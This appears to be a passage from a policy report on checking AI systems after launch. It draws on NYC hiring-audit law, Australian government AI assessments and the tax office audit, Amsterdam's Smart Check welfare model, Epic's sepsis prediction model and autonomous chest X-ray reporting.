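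Progress since the roadmap has been slow. The promised consortium began work in June 2026, in partnership with BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Bourne and Leader's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, a law firm's summary of the roadmap, lists a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework among the consortium's tasks. The National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which was still collecting evidence until 9 October 2026 on which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, 2026).

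The centre is part of a fund for new assurance methods, which the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts at £11 million, about 1% of the market's value in 2024. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap a publication of the previous government, so its remaining promises are less certain.

Better assessors won't help much if nobody hires them. According to Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, demand comes from regulation, legal liability or market expectations. Partnership on AI and Resaro say that a car dealer who refused to give a crash-test rating would lose the sale, but an AI supplier who says "trust us" loses nothing, because buyers have no common tests to ask for.

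Insurers could eventually demand such tests because they want to avoid claims. But Partnership on AI thinks that insurance needs much of the same groundwork as assurance, so insurance can't create the assurance market by itself. It would also mainly cover legal liability, which leaves out harms that nobody can sue for.

Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* describes a March 2026 workshop in Glasgow where Partnership on AI discussed these problems. Of those attending, 52% named low demand for assurance as one of the biggest gaps. Asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose public registers of AI uses and reporting of incidents. Some attendees sell assurance and would gain from a law that made others buy it. They also observed that customers request monitoring after release less than any other service, which is harder to attribute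 to self-interest. Most outside checking therefore stops at release, when continuous assurance is supposed to take over.

### What organisations have to do

The EU AI Act will make some checking compulsory, but providers will do most of it themselves. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider does this without an outside assessor by checking its own quality management, documentation and design, then signing a declaration.

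Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers need a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a national authority, unless they have fully applied the official European standards. AI inside a product that already needs outside inspection, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's procedure.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires *post-market monitoring*, in which the provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if somebody has died. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, following the provider's instructions.

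None of these duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 amending law postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems (a 16-month delay) and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (a one-year delay). A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. This exemption gives suppliers a reason to release early and describe later changes as minor.

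Many companies offer buyers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard, published in 2023, covers an organisation's *management system* for AI, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its AI work. An auditor looks for such things as risk assessments, impact assessments, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

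The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. One shop might accept wrong answers to 1% of questions about returns and another might accept 10%, and both could earn the certificate by following their own procedures. A certificate may also cover only part of a company. The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody will respond to an alarm, but a buyer still needs test results to know how often the agent is wrong.

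In the United States, the newest commitments are voluntary and concern companies that develop AI models or supply the hardware. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to appoint both an outside auditor and an internal team by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

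The accord therefore combines internal and external checks. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the standards that the auditor might apply are not due until a month later. An audit of OpenAI's models also would not show whether the shop's own refund agent works.

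### When an audit gives false comfort

Critics of assurance worry that a clean report makes people less careful. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and that monitoring after release catches half of such faults. Without an audit, 50 faults go unnoticed. A weak audit that catches 20 of the faulty systems before release reduces that to 40. But if companies stop monitoring because the reports are clean, all 80 remaining faults go unnoticed, and the public is worse off than with no audit. An auditor's detection rate therefore matters, but buyers rarely know it.

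Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, employers may use these tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate in its category. The result is called the *impact ratio*, and the 80% rule of thumb uses the same figure.

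The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. An applicant who reads that a tool has "passed a bias audit" could easily assume that the auditor checked much more than they did.

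*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

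Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and suppliers, and that people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. A legal duty to audit had created some demand for audits but had not solved the problems of data access and standards.

Kim and colleagues propose studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would discourage companies from treating assurance as a formality. New York's experience suggests that publication does little when a company can decide it has nothing to publish.

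Defenders of auditing can fairly reply that most of the employers published no audit, so no clean report could have misled their applicants. The larger failure was in the law's scope and enforcement, and repealing the audit requirement would not have made any hiring tool fairer. A better law could define which tools it covers, require a test of whether they predict job performance, and require auditors to disclose what they did not examine.

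The city's enforcement record also supports having a second checker. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

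## Obstacles in government

From September to November 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which writes the Australian government's policy on using AI, ran a trial of a draft form for assessing AI projects. Twenty-one government agencies volunteered to take part. The DTA's *Findings and recommendations* reports that in close to two-thirds of survey responses, participants said the form had revealed risks that existing processes would have missed.

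The form had 11 sections. In the first three, an official described the project's purpose, expected benefits and main risks. If every risk was low, a senior manager could approve the project at that point. Otherwise the official had to complete the other eight sections, explaining, for instance, how the team would measure fairness, monitor the system and step in when it failed.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* shows that the two-thirds figure means about 15 of 23 responses from 16 agencies. Agencies reported in only 41% of responses that the assessment had led to a change in the project. The other projects may have been sound already, or their teams may have recorded the new risks without changing the project.

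Officials struggled most with rating the risks, a challenge mentioned in 43% of responses. The questions were open-ended and covered social, ethical, legal and reputational harm. Officials also had to rate each risk as it would be after any safeguards, which meant judging the danger and the safeguard together, often before the system was built. An official who trusted human review could rate a risky project low and finish at section 3. The DTA accepts that underrating of this kind may be one reason so few projects went further.

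Legal review was the other main obstacle. Legal teams usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and some wanted to know exactly what they were approving. None of the 14 projects that went beyond section 3 completed the legal review before the trial ended.

Agencies reported 43 assessments. Of these, 22 covered low-risk projects and stopped at section 3, and agencies did not specify the type for another seven. Only two projects were rated high-risk, and only a handful of agencies assessed a system already in use. The form required a new assessment after a major change, but no project changed enough during the trial to need one. The trial is therefore fair evidence of how officials cope with a form at the start of a simple project, but it provides almost no evidence about continuous assurance.

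### What Australian agencies must now do

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published a revised form in December 2025. It has 12 sections, and the first four now determine whether a full assessment is needed. The DTA says officials rate the *inherent risk*, which is the risk before any safeguards. This makes it harder for an optimistic official to argue a project's rating down to "low".

An updated policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and makes assessment compulsory for AI uses within its scope. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start meeting that requirement for new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses that they have not yet assessed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* sets out what agencies must do:

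- finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment
- record the system and its accountable owner in an internal register
- monitor the system regularly once it is in use
- check the assessment again after a material change in the system's scope, usage or operation
- for high-risk uses, report the system to the DTA, put a board or senior executive in charge, and review it at least every 12 months.

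These rules cover much more of a system's life than the trial did. But they set no fixed interval for monitoring low- and medium-risk systems, and they let each agency choose its own indicators and thresholds.

They are also weaker on changes that a supplier makes. Agencies "should" monitor these changes, and could use contracts to get information about updates. If a supplier replaces the model behind a chatbot, the agency still uses the chatbot for the same purpose and in the same way. An official could conclude that nothing material had changed, although the old test results might no longer apply.

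The trial produced no strong evidence for a central body to oversee high-risk projects, but it included only two such projects, too few to settle the question. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) was still drafting terms of reference that December for a committee to advise on high-risk projects.

The Department of Social Services was still preparing for the new rules after they took effect. In January 2026 it listed most of the policy's requirements as "in development", with due dates running to December, according to an AI-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*.

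### An audit of the tax office

The Australian Taxation Office had far more AI in use than most of the agencies in the trial. In May 2024 it was running 43 models of its own, some of which help staff choose tax returns for review. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) found the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI "partly effective". The tax office's own rules required an ethics assessment for each model, but 74% of the models, or about 32, had no completed assessment.

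The Australian National Audit Office looked more closely at the 14 models that the tax office had put into use since July 2023. The table summarizes some of the auditors' findings.

| What the auditors looked for | Models with evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Approval from the business area before deployment | 14 of 14 |
| A signed memo closing the tests | 12 of 14 |
| Technical measures of performance in use | 1 of 14 |
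| A completed evaluation | 1 of 14 |
| Ongoing monitoring of reliability and fairness | 0 of 14 |
| Monitoring of effects such as staff time saved or revenue collected | 0 of 14 |

Most models had these final sign-offs, but the auditors found gaps in the project planning, risk management and assessment of ethical, privacy and legal questions that should have come before them. They saw no evidence that future users had tested the models or that anyone had set a minimum level of performance. They also found little monitoring or evaluation after launch.

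The missing evaluations are easier to excuse than the missing monitoring, because none of the models had been in use for a year. The tax office also said that technical measures are hard to develop for ten of the models because they look for patterns in data without labelled answers. That is a real difficulty, but staff could still have counted blank fields in the data or tracked how often tax officers rejected a model's suggestions.

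The tax office reported results for two older models that select claims for work-related expenses. Officers adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of closed cases for one model and 99.60% for the other. The regular reports did not compare these "strike rates" with the rates before the models arrived, so a reader could not tell how much the models had added. Strike rates also do not count the wrong claims that a model missed.

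The tax office also kept poor records. In March 2022 its internal auditors told a committee that they had found gaps in how the office governed AI and had given advice. When the national auditors asked to see that advice, the office could not find it.

More than 2,000 staff were also using publicly available AI tools that the tax office had approved. By December 2024 the office knew of six breaches of its policy on these tools, all self-reported by staff. That count leaves out any breaches that staff didn't recognise or chose not to report.

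The tax office agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations and planned to have a central register of models, with performance monitoring, by December 2026. The audit covered arrangements and records and did not test the models, so the models may all have been working well, but the tax office had little evidence of whether they were.

### British guidance for the whole life of a system

British civil servants have written guidance that focuses more on systems in use. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) introduces a testing framework, which a network of government testers released as a trial version that June. The framework's 11 principles include designing tests to suit the setting and monitoring for change. It also lists qualities to test, such as fairness, robustness and how clearly people can explain a system's results.

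Its "continuous defensive assurance model" covers planning, data preparation, development, deployment and monitoring. At each stage, a team runs tests, interprets the results in context and uses them to decide whether the system, or a change to it, is ready. Teams choose from a set of test modules based on the system's type, purpose and risk.

Departments can adapt the framework to their needs, which is sensible because a set of fixed rules and a chatbot need different tests. However, this also lets a hurried team choose the modules that end at launch. The announcement gives no results from any department that had used the framework.

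UK departments complete questionnaires before they launch a system. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes extending these to cover the rest of the system's life, adding three stages to the pre-launch review: *activation*, response to problems in use, and learning across departments.

Its example is a system that sends incoming letters to the right caseworkers. At activation, in the first weeks of live use, the department records what kinds of letter arrive, how accurately the system routes them and whether some groups wait longer. It uses these figures to set alert limits, and the project team formally hands the system to the staff who will run it. If a policy change later produces a new kind of letter and the system misroutes it, staff find the cause and share what they learned with other departments.

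Staff would also have to check these early results against correct answers, or the baseline would include any fault present from the first day.

Chakraborty compared four frameworks that UK departments are likely to meet: the EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles, a risk framework from the US standards body NIST, and the UK government's *AI Playbook*. Three barely cover activation as a separate step, and none sets up a proper way for organisations to learn from one another's failures. On Chakraborty's reading, the *AI Playbook* already covers monitoring in detail, including drift detection and repeat validation, so UK departments have written advice on monitoring, though they may not follow it.

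Chakraborty has a commercial interest in the proposal. Chakraborty is a doctoral researcher at the University of Portsmouth who also founded and runs Responsible Systems Ltd, which builds tools for activation and for monitoring in use. The paper discloses this as a "material conflict of interest" and says that departments could use any tools. The interest still matters because Chakraborty is the only author and activation is one of the two stages that the paper says other frameworks neglect. Readers can check the paper's comparison of frameworks because it gives a reason for every score and the frameworks are public.

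There is no evidence yet that the proposal works in a live service. Chakraborty suggests a trial in three to five departments, with at least six months of measurement before they adopt the model and 18 months after. Results would therefore take at least two years from the start of the trial.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check system before launch, measured it again in live use and acted on the results. The city's welfare department began designing the system in 2019 to predict which benefit applications needed investigation, a decision caseworkers had been making. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced, yet they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

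The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story in detail. It republishes a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newspaper *Trouw* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm had played a part in a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its training data came from about 3,400 past investigations.

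The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte were among those who approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates did not. Although the council persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants, it called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. The council wrote that screening everybody with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

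#### The choice of fairness measure

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model on this measure and three others.

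| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. This conflict is hard to avoid when groups have different base rates.

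The city's measure also understates the gap for people whose applications did not need investigating. It divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the size of the whole group, which includes people whose applications did need investigating and who therefore could not be wrongly flagged. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones. Among only those whose applications did not need investigating, the ratio was 1.7.

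The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had made the false positive share 13.7% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (0.137 ÷ 0.403), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

#### Correcting the model

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

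The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased the other way, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists *reweighted* its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants, and they did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link the model had learned between needing investigation and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants.

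After the correction, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other people. The city's bias analysis had not covered parents.

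#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports says this pilot ran from June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as April to July.

The number of investigations went up instead of down, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

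The training data may explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the cases in that data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such data will overestimate how often problems occur, so the threshold for flagging people was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised that threshold.

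The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. The group sizes and percentages are invented, but they show that 1,600 applications were too few to rule out chance.

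#### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

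Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks no amount of testing could have made the idea acceptable. He objects to using data about past behaviour to predict what citizens will do. He also points out that balancing results by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, replies that the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who were also biased.

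Both have a point. The city could not show that the model was fair or more effective, so it was right to stop using it on real applicants. But the caseworkers' screening should have to meet the same standard. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

The published accounts do not mention any limit that the city set, before the pilot, on the gap between groups. With such a limit, officials and critics could at least have agreed on what result would end the pilot.

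The city also left old evidence in its public register. The model's entry, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and chooses applications better than staff do. The entry omits the results of the pilot that contradicted both claims.

### Why checking stops at launch

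When a public body buys an AI system, it may be unable to see the system's logs or find out when the model changes. It can pay for a test before release, as Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry did for its crime statistics chatbot, but it needs ongoing access to keep testing the system. Chakraborty suggests that government contracts require suppliers to number their model versions, record changes and share raw logs. Departments already negotiate some of these terms, but inconsistently.

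The Australian Taxation Office built its 14 models itself and had full access to them, so better contracts would not have helped. Nobody had a clear duty to keep checking the models. The data scientists offered no standard support to the people who used a model after launch, and the office had not clearly defined who was accountable for each one. Australia's new rule that every system must have a named owner is a simple remedy, but it will achieve little if the owner has no time to read the results or no power to switch the system off.

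Skills are scarce at every level. Participants in the DTA's trial said that officials filling in the form "don't know what they don't know". The tax office was building a system to monitor all its models, but lacked staff with the right skills. Even the Australian National Audit Office says it is still developing the ability to test AI tools technically, which is one reason it examined the tax office's governance first.

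Funding for work after launch is also uncertain. In June 2024, four of the five projects in the tax office's AI strategy, including the one to monitor its models, reported uncertain or tight funding. Unlike a launch, which has a set date and budget, monitoring needs funding every year and gives ministers nothing to announce. The business case for a system should include the salaries of the staff who will check it, because that money will be much harder to find after approval.

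Public bodies also cite data protection law, particularly when the evidence concerns nationality or ethnic background. In Amsterdam, the law prevented the city from giving outsiders records about individual applicants, but not from comparing groups. Reporters therefore wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind.

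The arrangement was slow, and the reporters had to trust the city's figures. City staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data, so some results differed slightly from those the city had published earlier. Still, the arrangement gave outsiders far more than they had obtained elsewhere. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. A public body that keeps its data and test code usable could offer an auditor the same access that Amsterdam gave the reporters.

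## Obstacles in hospitals

Hospitals, like the Australian Taxation Office, often use predictive models without first checking them on their own cases. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released it in 2018 to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

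Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the sepsis model. In 2021, Wong, Otles and others published an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites the test's other results. At an alert score of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value, or PPV), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

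One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert adds little. When Kamran and others counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing.

### A better model with many false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. The first test across several health systems appeared in February 2026, more than three years after the release. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits, about 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

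The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Part of the apparent improvement from 0.63 is due to the 2021 study defining sepsis differently. When Wong and colleagues ran the old version on the same patients as the new one, it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version still did better at every site.

To compare the sites, the researchers found the alert score at which the model caught 60% of cases in each.

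| Health system | AUROC | Alert score | PPV | Flagged visits per true case | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 8 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 4 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 4 | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 5 | 20% |

The number of flagged visits per true case is 1 ÷ PPV. In the Michigan test, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. The model flagged 25 of those and missed 16. It also flagged about 163 of the other 959 visits, so only 25 of its 188 flags were right.

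The AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth but a higher PPV, mainly because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

The last column of the table also matters. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of those, or only 42% of all cases.

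### How the test changes the verdict

A hospital can't safely copy another's settings. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. The model also predicts sepsis better in some parts of a hospital than in others. When Dutta and colleagues tested its predictions for the next eight hours at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are harder to tell apart because almost all of them are very ill.

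The definition of sepsis matters as much as where a score is tested. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores, from 198,494 visits, against three standard definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV at a balanced alert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

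The model does best on AUROC under SEP-1 and best on false alarms under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it. A hospital should choose the definition, like the threshold, before anyone sees the results.

The unit of analysis can change a model's measured performance even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals in two ways. When they counted each hospitalisation once, using its highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked for each hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

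The first method, counting by hospitalisation, makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm three days earlier didn't count. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. This count is still useful to a manager drawing up a list of patients to watch, but a nurse who has just received an alert needs the hourly count.

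The figure of 0.62 may not apply to hospitals that tune the model, since these three hospitals had not tuned it. Dutta and colleagues used a tuned version and got 0.84 for the same eight-hour period, but they also calculated the figure differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to tuning.

The two teams that studied alert fatigue disagree about the remedy. Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts about a patient for a time after the first. In their analysis, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They explain that an early false alarm can silence a later, correct alert. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore count how many patients develop sepsis while alerts are muted.

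### How many hospitals check their models

In the American Hospital Association's annual survey of information technology in US hospitals, most hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 said they had checked at least some of them on their own patients. Smaller shares said they had checked all or most of their models, as *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also found.

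| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The choice between these columns explains why analyses of the 2023 survey seem to contradict one another. Some report that 80% of hospitals checked accuracy and 73% checked bias, but *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports only 61% and 44%. It does not define what counted as checking, but its figures are close to the 63% and 45% that Huang and colleagues give for hospitals that checked all or most of their models. A hospital that tested one of its 20 models would count towards the 80% but not the 63%.

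The figures also depend on which hospitals are counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures for 2024, when 66% of hospitals evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, 53% evaluated them for bias and 53% monitored them. It appears to include hospitals whose models run outside the patient record system, and these hospitals may have less experience of checking models.

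Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't were more often small, rural or independent. In 2024, 38% of independent hospitals monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals in larger groups. They gave more weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that responded less often, but this can't correct for any hospitals that ignored the survey because they had no checks to report.

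Some respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had tested their hospital's models for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so the doctors using the models are unlikely to know either. A "yes" doesn't show whether the hospital ran a careful study or only looked briefly at a supplier's chart.

Hospitals are adding tools that are harder to check than predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was to draft clinical notes from recordings of appointments. A note can omit an important symptom even if every sentence in it is accurate, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong, as a sepsis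 alert can under a given definition of sepsis.

### Why checking is difficult

Hospitals often don't own the models they use. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their patient record system. Epic set the design and inputs for the second version of its sepsis model. Mass General Brigham matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. It could measure the model's errors and choose an alert score, but Epic would have to make any more fundamental change.

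Testing also takes staff and time. Mass General Brigham ran the model for over five months before deciding whether to use it, and did so silently so that the scores could not influence the care that the researchers were measuring. Staff at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied already depended on the alerts, so these systems could not test both versions silently. They switched to the new version and kept the old one running in the background. This is a practical way to compare two versions, but a small hospital may have nobody to analyse the results. Paige Nong, who led the study that McDill describes, warns that hospitals with less money tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which developers may have designed for very different patients.

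Diagnoses are late and uncertain. Under Sepsis-3, a hospital counts a case when a patient's organ function worsens around the time doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If doctors don't notice that a patient has sepsis, they do neither, so the case never enters the data and the model's failure to warn about it doesn't count as a miss.

The alert can also influence the diagnosis. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look right. Successful treatment can have the opposite effect and make a correct warning look false. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals switched to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. However, those hospitals were already using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show what the rates would have been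 without alerts.

Small subgroups are another obstacle. Tuttle and colleagues had only 54 sepsis cases among patients under 34. The model caught 35% of them, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 49%. Among patients over 69, the model wrongly flagged almost a third of those without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. The overall AUROC of 0.86 doesn't show the missed cases in younger patients or the false alarms in older ones.

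Finally, hospitals divide responsibility for evaluating models. In the 2024 survey, 74% said that more than one group was accountable for this, and 38% named at least four. Doctors, data analysts and managers can all contribute, but one person needs the authority to switch off the sepsis alert the same night it starts firing on every third patient.

### When no human reads the X-ray

The sepsis model only advises staff, but some radiology software could issue reports that no human has read. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers whether British hospitals could use such software for chest X-rays that show nothing wrong. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The company Oxipit already has European approval for such a product, but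 British hospitals can't use it without a human reader because the rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off each report.

Such software has to miss very few abnormal X-rays. In studies that Nash and colleagues cite, it caught more than 99% of them but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays, so a radiologist would still have to read the rest.

At present, a hospital can check AI by comparing its results with radiologists' reports. If the software works alone, radiologists no longer write reports for the X-rays it clears. A missed tumour might be discovered only when the patient returns months later with worse symptoms. Nash and colleagues think hospitals can't rely on people to report such errors, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

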